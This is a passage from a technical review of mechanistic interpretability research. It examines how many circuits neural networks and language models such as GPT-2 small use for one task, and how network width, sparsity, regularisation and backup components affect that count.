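Even a network with one unit can solve this task in many ways. If the unit feeds its full value back to itself, it holds the number steady, so the input and output weights must multiply to 1. If it has no feedback and the delay is one unit of time, the number fades to 37% of its starting value, so the weights must multiply to 2.72 to compensate. Any feedback strength in between also works, as long as the weights make up for the fading.

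Ordinary training from small starting weights produces a solution close to the first, with a single persistent signal. When Qian and Pehlevan looked for networks that keep their total activity low, they found solutions that pass the number along a chain of many different patterns and amplify it just before the output. These networks were more sensitive to noise, so requiring robustness excluded the most extreme of them.

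The number of sizeable singular values in the recurrent weights rose as low activity became more important, even though the task stayed the same. The participation ratio of the networks' activity stayed low unless they also had to resist noise. A task therefore does not necessarily determine the rank of a network's weights, and a rank computed from the network's activity can miss differences in the rank of its weights.

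### Agreement between networks and circuits within them

None of these studies counts the circuits in a single network, and their measures would miss many differences that affect such a count. Suppose one network computes an intermediate value with a single unit, and another has five copies of that unit, any one of which is enough. Under zero ablation, the first network has one perfect circuit and the second has 31. Yamins and Nayebi count identical units only once when they define strong alignment, so the two layers would be perfectly aligned. Their zippering theorems assume there are no such duplicates.

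The measure of dynamics, Dynamical Similarity Analysis, can also miss a difference in the number of circuits. If a researcher duplicated every unit in a recurrent network and halved the recurrent weights to compensate, the activity would follow the same path over time, apart from its scale. The analysis would find little or no difference between the two networks, although the doubled one has far more subgraphs and probably more circuits. The distance between weights doesn't measure the number of circuits either, since two networks with very different weights might each contain one circuit.

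Differences between networks also don't show how many pathways each network has. If half of the networks in a set used the clock algorithm and half used the pizza algorithm, each might still have only one pathway. If every network used both algorithms, the networks would look alike even though each had two pathways.

The used-axis budget may still help predict circuit counts, because it limits how many copies of a mechanism fit in a layer. A layer of 100 units has room for 20 separate copies of a mechanism that needs five units, but only one full copy of a mechanism that needs 80. This would fit the finding that networks trained on more logic gates have fewer explanations. The budget sets only an upper limit on full copies, since training might leave the spare units idle. A network could also still duplicate part of the larger mechanism.

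Testing this would require an estimate of m(ε), and Yamins and Nayebi suggest retraining networks at restricted widths. If a network with 12 units in a layer reaches the target loss, m(ε) for that layer is at most 12. A failure at 11 would be weaker evidence that m(ε) is above 11, because training might have missed a solution. For networks small enough to search exhaustively, a researcher could estimate m(ε) for each task and check whether the tasks with the lowest values have the largest number of minimal circuits at a fixed width.

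## Network width, regularisation and training as rival causes

Such a test has to hold width fixed because width changes the count even when the task stays the same. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 in the narrowest networks to 910,000 in the widest in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Effects this large could easily hide an effect of the task or be mistaken for one.

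### Wider networks have more subgraphs

A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of w units and one output has w² + 3w connections, and each extra connection doubles the number of subgraphs.

| Units per hidden layer | Connections | Subgraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 18 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 28 | about 268 million |
| 5 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

The number of subgraphs grows about a billionfold from the first row to the last, but the median number of circuit-first explanations grows only about 24,000-fold, so the wide networks had far fewer explanations per subgraph than the narrow ones.

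Idle connections alone could produce the whole increase. Suppose a network with five units per layer uses two of them exactly as a narrow network would, and the other three always output 0. All 30 extra connections are then idle, and the network has 2³⁰ times as many perfect circuits, although it computes the answer in the same way. Trained networks are unlikely to have this many idle connections, but even 15 would multiply the count by 32,768.

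The rule that a circuit must leave out more than 30% of the components may also have contributed. If "components" means connections, a circuit can keep at most six of the ten in the narrowest network and 27 of the 40 in the widest. Consider an XOR circuit with one unit to detect that at least one input is on, one to detect that both are on, and one to combine the results. It needs seven connections, so the search would miss it in the narrowest network but could find it in the widest.

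The algorithm-first search selects where to place each step of a formula, though not which connections to use, and wider networks offer more places. With one unit per step, there are 12 ways to place two steps among four hidden units and 90 ways among ten, a 7.5-fold increase. If a step can occupy a group of units, the count rises from 50 to 57,002, or about 1,140-fold. The observed rise of about 460-fold is between these two increases, so it doesn't require any new algorithms either.

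The extra explanations may not all be trivial, because a wider layer also has room for real copies of a circuit. Counting only minimal circuits would separate these copies from the effect of idle connections.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports that larger hidden layers lead to significantly more equivalent circuits. Its abstract doesn't give the size of the increase, so we can't tell whether width or task complexity had the larger effect.

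Network width and task simplicity may not be separate causes. In the student-teacher experiments of *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, most of the extra redundancy appeared only once the student was as wide as the teacher. On this account, redundancy depends on how much width the network has beyond what the task needs, and a simpler task needs less.

### Why sparsity penalties might do little

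The same workshop paper found that L1 regularisation and orthogonalisation correlate only weakly with uniqueness. The L1 result is surprising because L1 regularisation adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss, which should discourage copies. Suppose a ReLU unit has to pass on a signal at full strength, so its input weight times its output weight must be 1. The L1 penalty is smallest when both weights are 1, which gives a penalty of 2. If two copies each carry half the signal, each needs two weights of 0.71, and the total penalty is 2.83. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, gives a penalty of 2 in both cases.

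One possible explanation is that L1 regularisation removes copies but leaves idle connections behind. The earlier example with three identical AND units had nine connections, 169 perfect circuits and three minimal ones. If a penalty sets all the weights of two units to zero, only one minimal circuit remains, but 64 circuits still pass the test because the six idle connections can be kept or dropped in any combination. A search that ignored connections with zero weight would avoid counting these variants separately.

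Orthogonalisation usually adds a penalty that pushes the units in a layer towards perpendicular weights, so that no two units respond to the same combination of inputs. With two inputs, at most two units in the first layer can have perpendicular weights, which limits what the penalty can achieve there. The penalty may also work against the task, because a unit that detects "at least one" of A and B and a unit that detects "both" can have identical weights and differ only in their cut-offs. Penalising parallel weights therefore discourages this useful pair as well as redundant copies.

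### Noise, stopping points and input balance

When Méloux and colleagues added noise to the training inputs, the average number of circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit had more interpretations. Losing a single idle connection would have reduced the number of circuits slightly more than the noise did. The rise in interpretations is a reason not to say that noise makes explanations more unique in general.

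When training stops can also matter, because it affects how far the outputs are from the cut-off. In the earlier example, five hidden units all compute AND and contribute equally to the output. If the output is exactly 0 when it should be, and training gradually strengthens the five contributions until the average squared error falls to 0.01, the output on the input 1, 1 depends on how often that input appeared in training.

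| Share of training inputs that are 1, 1 | Output on 1, 1 when training stops | Units needed to exceed 0.5 | Perfect circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.86 | 3 | 16 |
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 4 | 6 |
| 1/16 | 0.60 | 5 | 1 |

All three networks have the same units and get every input right. The rarer the input, the less its error adds to the average, so training stops while the output is still close to the cut-off and the network needs every unit to stay correct. Changing the stopping threshold also changes the number of perfect circuits. With a share of 1/4, stopping at an error of 0.04 leaves one perfect circuit, and stopping at 0.0025 leaves 16.

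If every network trains for the same number of steps, networks learning a harder gate will tend to stop at a higher error, with smaller margins and fewer circuits. This difference could easily look like an effect of task complexity. Using all four inputs equally often does not make the gates comparable either, because AND outputs 1 for one of the four inputs, XOR for two and OR for three.

Méloux and colleagues found several explanations in untrained networks. Such networks would make a useful baseline, because learning can't have caused any difference between AND and XOR that already exists among them.

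### More circuits within networks, more agreement between them

Huang and colleagues found that separately trained recurrent networks became more alike as they got wider. This seems to be the opposite of width's effect in the circuit studies, but those studies count subgraphs inside a single network, while Huang and colleagues compared networks with one another. Wider networks can be more like each other and also contain more circuits each.

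Suppose a task has two possible mechanisms, each needing one unit, and training assigns every unit to one of them at random. The share of units that use the first mechanism has a standard deviation across networks of 25 percentage points when each network has four units, but only 5 points when each has 100. The wider networks therefore have nearly the same mix of mechanisms, but they contain many more circuits. If any one unit is enough alone, every non-empty set of units is a perfect circuit, so the number of perfect circuits rises from 15 to 2¹⁰⁰ − 1.

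The example shows that the findings are compatible, but it doesn't explain why wider recurrent networks agree more. Similarly, a sparsity penalty, which is a form of regularisation, can make networks resemble each other without leaving each one with a single circuit.

### Transformers trained with sparse weights

Stricter constraints can make a network much sparser than a mild penalty does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One model's circuit for that task had 12 nodes and nine edges.

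On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models (models with mostly non-zero weights) that predicted text equally well. But there weren't necessarily fewer circuits. Smaller circuits leave more room for copies, so the number of circuits could even rise as their size falls.

Gao and colleagues provide some evidence against full backups, because deleting a circuit's few nodes from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task. But this test can't show that a circuit is unique, because deleting one circuit can also break others that share its parts, as in the earlier AND network with ten minimal circuits.

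Some redundancy also remained after the sparse training. In a circuit that counts how deeply a list is nested, attention in one layer wrote the nesting depth, and attention in the next layer largely repeated it. Gao and colleagues checked this by replacing the later signal with a rescaled copy of the earlier one, which damaged the model's predictions about a sixth as much as setting the later signal to zero. They then removed the repetition by hand and strengthened the earlier signal to compensate, so the circuit they describe is simpler than the one in the model.

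Their search made 256 attempts for each model and task to find one small circuit. Comparing the successful attempts would be an easy way to start looking for alternatives. Drori (2026) did something close to this in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, running a similar search 100 times on one sparse model with different random starting points. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. In every prompt used for the search, the two names had different genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name worked equally well.

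Of the 100 attempts, 77 reached the target, but the resulting circuits gave sharply different results on new prompts where both names had the same gender. Many of them nearly always gave the wrong pronoun on these prompts, although the full model was right 81% of the time. A single sparse model therefore contained many circuits that passed the same test but behaved differently on other prompts.

It's less clear that the model itself uses all of these circuits. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The search found a circuit that outputs "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, a task the model had no reason to learn. That circuit had about 30 nodes and an accuracy above 95%, while the circuit for the sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", had about ten nodes. Since the search can build a circuit for a nonsense task, it can also inflate a count of circuits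 for a real one. All 100 attempts used a sparse model, so they can't show whether a dense one would have had more circuits.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) asked whether sparsity makes a model use one circuit for differently worded versions of a task. They found that Gao and colleagues' sparse models still used different circuits for different wordings of two coding tasks. The circuits overlapped more as the models became sparser. But for the quotation-mark task, the overlap with circuits for a different task rose by a similar amount, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

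Whether sparsity makes circuits smaller depends on how the sparsity arises and what the researcher counts. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image-recognition transformers after training. Their circuits then contained about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, but only because weights had disappeared throughout the models. The circuits' share of nodes rose slightly, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points from 15.0%. An overall loss of weights doesn't fully explain Gao and colleagues' result, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse language models on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

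### Controls for a test of task complexity

A fair test would compare tasks with the same number of outputs, in networks of the same shape, with the same regularisation penalties. It would stop training at the same error on every input, not at the same average error or after the same number of steps. Since equal errors can still leave different margins inside the network, it would help to count minimal circuits as well as perfect ones, and to count both in untrained networks that happen to compute each gate.

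Comparisons of larger models also need controls for the circuit search. Zhang trimmed circuits to match their models equally well before comparing them, because a less faithful circuit can be smaller for that reason alone. Zhang also gave a dense model the same extra training as the pruned models. The extra training by itself enlarged the dense model's circuits by 0.24 percentage points. Without this comparison, the whole increase in circuit size would have looked like an effect of pruning.

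Overlap between circuits should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits repeatedly from the same transformer and compared their ten highest-scoring groups of connections. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 in a model with 75% of its weights set to zero, so the high overlap is weak evidence of a stable circuit. When Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with a sparse one, the overlap between their top ten attention heads fell from 0.67 to 0.03 if ties were broken at random instead of by the heads' order in the model. If a study used overlap to decide whether two circuits were different, the number of circuits it counted could vary widely with choices like these.

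Spare width is the hardest factor to control because complexity may affect the circuit count by changing how much width is spare. At a fixed width, the simpler task leaves more units spare. Researchers could instead train each task at several widths and compare networks with room for the same number of copies. With one hidden layer, a copy of AND takes one unit and a copy of either XOR method takes two, so an AND network with three hidden units and an XOR network with six both have room for three copies. If training gives both networks about the same number of copies of each step, complexity affects the count mainly by changing the spare width. If the AND network still has more copies, something else about the simpler task encourages redundancy.

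## Many circuits for one task in pre-trained models

Pre-trained language models allow few of these controls, since researchers can't change a model's width or search all its subgraphs. But comparing tasks within one model holds width and training constant, so neither can explain why one task has more circuits than another. Researchers can also find one circuit and then look for another that uses different parts. Chen and colleagues did this for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and found two very different circuits for each.

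### Searching for a second circuit

The main example is the indirect-object task, in which the model chooses between two names and the correct one can come first or second. After "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", the answer is Jason. After "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", it is Justin. A circuit gets a prompt right if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing scores 50%.

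The search gives each of the model's edges a score l, which a function σ converts into a number between 0 and 1. The higher this number, the more likely the search is to keep the edge. Training adjusts the scores, but not the model's weights, to minimise

loss = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

L_fidelity is high when the circuit does the task badly. L_complete is high when the rest of the network can still do the task without the circuit. The other two terms are

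L_sparsity = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l), summed over all edges

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l), summed over the edges of circuits already found

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. The λs set how much each term counts. A new edge adds only to the sparsity term, while an edge from an earlier circuit adds to both. If λ_o were four times λ_s, an old edge would cost five times as much as a new one. The search can still keep an old edge that helps the circuit enough.

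Chen and colleagues then test the circuit under zero ablation, and they call one that passes a sheaf.

For the name task, Chen and colleagues found two circuits that each score 100%. One has 1,158 edges and the other has 1,289, and they share only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. That is about twice the overlap expected by chance, since two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges (1.9%), although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

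The overlap is much higher for nodes, at 64.2%. Each circuit uses about 70% of the model's nodes, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. The two circuits mostly use the same components but connect them differently.

### Nine tasks and twenty runs

The other tasks test grammar or the ability to follow Python code. The table gives the results for a pair of circuits from the search with the overlap penalty. It also gives the overlap for another pair, from searches that differed only in their random starting points. The last column comes from 20 runs with the penalty. It gives the number of edges that all 20 circuits share, out of the number that appear in at least one.

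| Task | Example of the choice | Accuracy of the pair | Overlap with penalty | Overlap without penalty | Edges in all 20 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Jason or Dustin | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 11 of 7,382 |
| Grammar tasks combined | any of the next six | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 37 of 5,289 |
| Pronoun gender | "herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 15 of 5,791 |
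| Pronoun number | "herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 10 of 4,890 |
| Noun number | these "eyes" or "eye" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 17 of 3,440 |
| Noun number, irregular nouns | that "hypothesis" or "hypotheses" | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 9 of 3,252 |
| Noun number after an adjective | this displeased "senator" or "senators" | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 22 of 4,469 |
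| Noun number, irregular nouns after an adjective | this unemployed "child" or "children" | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 25 of 5,063 |
| Python documentation | which variable comes next | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 18 of 7,314 |

Chen and colleagues did not test whether any property of a task predicts these overlaps. The table isn't enough to settle the question, because it has only one pair of circuits per task for each kind of search, and the ranking of tasks by overlap depends on the search. For example, the combined grammar tasks have the second-lowest overlap with the penalty but the highest without it. Overlap also measures how different two circuits are, not how many circuits there are.

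The intersections of 20 circuits are small, partly because an intersection can only shrink or stay the same as runs accumulate. The remaining shared edges still need explaining, since 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have none in common. For the name task, the number of shared edges fell from 213 after two runs to 11 after sixteen and then stopped falling.

Other search methods also return different circuits without any penalty. The method of Conmy and colleagues removes edges one at a time, and the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues changed only that order, the circuits for the name task had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit.

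They repeated their own search on Pythia-160M, another small language model, and again found few edges that appeared in all 20 circuits (between 4 and 87, depending on the task). This is weaker evidence that several good circuits exist, because average accuracy was only about 80% on some tasks, including the name task.

### Why very different circuits can agree

Chen and colleagues' theorem about agreement between very different subgraphs relies on adding up the contributions of individual connections. Suppose five connections each change the margin between the right answer and the alternative by a fixed amount: a adds 2.0, b adds 1.1, c adds 1.4, d adds 1.8, and e subtracts 3.3.

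| Connections kept | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 3.0 | Right |
| a, b | 3.1 | Right |
| c, d | 3.2 | Right |
| c, d, e | −0.1 | Wrong |
| a, b, e | −0.2 | Wrong |

The circuit with a and b shares no connections with the one with c and d, yet their margins differ by only 0.1. Both margins are so far above zero that the two circuits score the same on accuracy.

The theorem's proof uses a counting argument that such coincidences are common. For example, there are 15,504 ways to choose a five-edge circuit from 20 edges. If each edge adds between 0 and 1 to the margin, every circuit's total lies between 0 and 5, and rounding to the nearest half leaves 11 possible values. At least 1,410 circuits must therefore share the same rounded value. Any one circuit shares three or more edges with only 1,125 others, so at least two of these 1,410 circuits have no more than two edges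 in common. Their margins differ by at most 0.5. If the full network's margin is large and both circuits' margins are close to it, the two circuits give the same answer.

The counting argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could agree on a wrong answer. The theorem therefore also assumes that both stay close to the full model. It further assumes that each edge's contribution is nearly independent of which other edges remain. In a transformer, this assumption can easily fail when a circuit leaves out 97% of the edges.

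The guarantee also weakens quickly as the task grows. With two prompts instead of one, the 11 possible values become 121 pairs of values, and counting guarantees only 129 circuits with the same pair, too few to ensure that two of them overlap little. GPT-2 small has 156 removable edges in the proof's simplified graph. Even if the tolerance were as large as the biggest single contribution, counting alone would stop guaranteeing any match after about 20 prompts, with one margin per prompt. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect several circuits, but the evidence that GPT-2 contains them comes from the searches.

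### When the complement fails

When Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two circuits for the name task, the rest of the model scored 46.2%. It scored 45.8% when they removed the second instead. Scores this close to chance don't necessarily mean that nothing else in the model can do the task, because removing the first circuit also removes part of the second, leaving 1,193 of its 1,289 edges (93%) in place.

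The five-connection example shows how this can happen. Removing a and b leaves c and d intact, but it also leaves e, which outweighs them, so the circuit with c and d works only when e is removed too. In GPT-2, removing either circuit leaves more than 30,000 edges that can interfere with the other circuit but are absent when that circuit runs alone.

The missing 7% could also be essential. The search makes this more likely, because L_complete rewards a circuit for including edges that the rest of the network needs. The complement's near-chance performance is therefore partly a result of the search, and it doesn't show that a circuit is unique.

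Removing either of the two circuits ruins GPT-2's performance on the task, so they are not backups that must both be removed to switch off the behaviour. The earlier network with four AND units, by contrast, stays correct after losing one of them.

### Asking a circuit to match more

In the five-connection example, 22 of the 32 possible selections give the right answer. Only four of them, including the full set, keep the margin within 0.25 of its original value. Requiring a circuit to match more of the model's output should likewise rule out many alternatives.

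Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with another search method, Edge Pruning. They ran it from different random starting points, with the goal of either matching the model's probabilities for every possible next word or only choosing the right answer.

| Task | What the search tries to match | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
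| Indirect object | All next-word probabilities | 0.34 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Indirect object | The answer only | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Python documentation | All next-word probabilities | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |
| Python documentation | The answer only | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |

The difference is large on both tasks. The circuits that match all probabilities are bigger, but this raises the overlap expected by chance to only about 0.8% for the name task and 5% for the Python task, so size alone can't explain an overlap of 34%.

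This is the best evidence in the study that what a circuit has to do affects how much circuits vary. It fits the finding by Méloux and colleagues that networks trained on more logic gates tend to have fewer explanations. But the richer goal also gives the search more information about which edges to keep, so it may steer every run towards the same circuit even if others exist. Collecting circuits from both searches and testing them all against the full set of probabilities could separate these possibilities.

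### A core that the whole task needs

The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits for the name task form a working circuit of their own, with more than 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues searched within it and found that three edges were enough for 86.7%. The three edges form a chain:

input → first feed-forward layer → head 10.7 → output

So all 20 circuits contain the same small circuit that can do most of the task alone. Their low overlap hides this because it counts essential edges the same as edges that make no difference.

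A circuit seems to need this core of three edges only when it has to handle both sentence templates. When Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they banned the edges from the start, the search never found a circuit above 80%. For each template alone, however, it found a sparse circuit that worked well without any of the three edges.

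Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the core is not indispensable. It may instead show that half of the task is easier than the whole. The answer is always the first name in one template and always the second in the other, so a circuit for a single template could copy the name in that position without checking which name appears twice. A circuit for the mixed task can't use this shortcut. On this reading, there are more ways to solve a simpler task without a particular set of edges, as one would expect if adding a requirement removes solutions. The result comes from one task, though, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the circuits use these shortcuts.

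Chen and colleagues also argue that no single edge of the core is indispensable. They tested this by removing core edges from the full model and leaving all other edges in place.

| Core edges removed | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The claim is true of each edge alone, but the model depends heavily on the three edges as a set. It can lose any one of them but not any two, so removing edges one at a time would not reveal their importance.

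The pattern is also odd for a chain, because cutting one link already stops any signal from travelling its full length, so cutting a second should do no further harm. Since accuracy falls from over 99% to about 31%, the edges must also affect the output through other routes. For instance, the first feed-forward layer sends its output to many later components. An accuracy of 31% is well below chance, so the damaged model still distinguishes the names but usually ranks the wrong one higher.

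Head 10.7 is a surprising part of a circuit for this task. Wang and colleagues had classed it as a Negative Name Mover Head, which lowers the score of whichever name it attends to. In the intact model, it attends mostly to the right name, so it lowers the right answer's score.

The three-edge circuit may succeed because it removes the information that normally directs the head's attention. Without that information, the head would attend equally to every word. A name that appears twice would then lose about twice as much score as a name that appears once, leaving the right name ahead. If this explanation is correct, the circuit gets the right answer by using the head in a way that the intact model doesn't.

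### Backup components

Chen and colleagues distinguish their circuits from GPT-2 small's backup heads for this task, which take over only after the model is damaged. They say their circuits are all present and active during normal operation. However, they tested each circuit with the rest of the model set to zero, which shows what the circuit can do alone but not how much the intact model relies on it.

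Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

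A backup is hard to find while the main components are working. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small, and the average margin fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. When they also removed the eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on every measurement made of it in the intact model.

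Their method therefore measures each head twice:

score = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

The score is high for backups and low for heads that are important in both conditions. It ranks a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to 40%, so the method depends on removing the right heads, not just on disturbing the model.

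Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, challenge the idea that backups switch on after damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed the signal from those neurons gradually. At a dose λ of 1 the signal was normal, at 0 it carried no information about the answer, and at −1 it was the signal for the opposite answer. Within this range, the contribution of a typical later component followed a straight line:

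contribution = own + γλ

Here *own* is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the main signal. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal. Suppose *own* is 1 and γ is −1. In the intact model, the contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, so the component seems inactive. Removing the main signal sets λ to 0, and the contribution rises to 1. The component has followed the same rule throughout, even though it seems to have switched on.

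Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach also followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

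*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls a related effect anti-erasure. If one component adds 3 to the margin and a later one responds by subtracting 1, removing the first lowers the margin by only 2, because the later one no longer subtracts. This can happen without a second circuit, even though it looks like a backup taking over. Self-repair after an ablation is therefore weak evidence of multiple circuits unless the component that responds can do the job itself.

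### Every subset of twelve neurons

The exhaustive search in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) used three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and questions that take two steps to answer. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step gives Simba, and the second gives Scar.

For each question and model, the study selected 12 neurons that strongly affected the answer. It then replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone, such as who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba instead of Scar. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

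The study then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to flip the answer, and the smallest successful subsets had between one and eight. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. The results depended heavily on the model's original margin.

| Original margin | Cases where the full group flips the answer | Cases with two disjoint flipping subsets |
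|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 or higher | 13 | 4 |

The researchers chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing results from one of the models. That model also had the largest margins and the fewest disjoint subsets on the questions shared by all three models, so differences between models might explain some of the pattern.

Simply adding up the neurons' effects would also produce much of it. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.8. If the margin is 3, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 6, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight from a group of 12 must overlap. The real effects were close to additive, though subsets usually had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects.

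Finding two disjoint subsets of units that each flip a model's answer doesn't show that the model has two circuits, because a subset that flips an answer is different from a circuit that sustains it. If a network's only circuit is two units in a row, setting either unit to zero breaks the circuit, so there are two disjoint ways to change the answer. In the two-chain network from the first section, either chain alone can sustain the answer, so a subset has to disable both chains to change it.

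The margin should also affect the two counts in opposite directions. When the margin is large, fewer subsets can flip the answer. But a circuit can also differ more from the full model and still give the right answer, so more circuits should pass an accuracy test. A study that used confidence to predict how many circuits a task has could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which it counted.

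Replacing the 12 neurons' values typically raised the score of the intermediate answer by 4.1 and lowered the score of the right answer by 3.7. The flips therefore depend both on removing part of a circuit and on adding a signal that favours another answer.

An earlier experiment in the same study shows how much this choice can matter. In a smaller model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city. Counting subsets under zero ablation would therefore have counted different ways to remove that signal.

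### Redundancy in a model of cells

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells rather than on language. Kendiukhov removed features, which are patterns that a second network extracts from the model's activity, and measured the effect on features in a later layer.

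Removing two features together had about 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For three features from the same biological pathway, the ratio was 0.59. Of 5,000 measured effects of removing three features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and seven were larger. The one set of three that mixed two pathways had a similar ratio, 0.56, so features with different biological roles seemed to overlap about as much.

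A ratio below 1 doesn't imply spare circuits, although Kendiukhov interprets these results as massive redundancy. If two features are consecutive steps in a single chain, removing either one causes the full damage, and removing both causes no more. The joint effect is then half the sum of the individual effects, even though the network has no backup. If two features are full backups for each other, removing either one has no effect but removing both has a large one, so the joint effect exceeds the sum. Gong and colleagues found this second pattern in GPT-2 small, but it almost never appeared in Geneformer. The features' effects in Geneformer overlap, but this overlap is at least as consistent with shared steps in one circuit as with several interchangeable circuits.

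## Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Two circuits that share few connections, like the pair that Chen and colleagues found for the name task, may use different mechanisms or variants of the same one. Overlap can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also compare what the circuits do. They can run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other, test their shared core, or swap parts between them.

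### What each test can detect

Suppose a network computes XOR with three pairs of units. Two of the pairs are copies, each with one unit for "at least one" and one for "both". The third has one unit for "A but not B" and one for "B but not A". Each pair is a perfect circuit, and no two pairs share a unit.

| Test | Two copies of "at least one" and "both" | One of those copies and the other pair |
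|---|---|---|
| Run each circuit on all four inputs | Both always right | Both always right |
| Keep only the units they share | Nothing left | Nothing left |
| Replace one unit with its best match from the other circuit | Always right | Wrong on one input |

Only exchanging parts between circuits distinguishes a copy from a second pathway. Two circuits can both handle new inputs while using different algorithms, and a circuit that fails on new inputs may use the right method but lack one part that those inputs need. Exchanging parts is harder in a language model because nobody knows in advance which parts match.

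### Rare words and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues used versions of all three tests on their copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five again, then has to produce the target. The rule is the same for rare and common words. They sorted words of similar length into four bands by frequency in the models' training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with a fresh sample of words each time.

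| Model size (parameters) | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands | Share of accuracy kept by the strict core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

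In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared little more than a third of their connections. But circuits from the same band shared hardly any more, so most of the difference between circuits was not due to word frequency.

Circuits also worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. The main exception was in the largest model, where circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits kept more connections. The smaller circuits may have left out something that rare words need.

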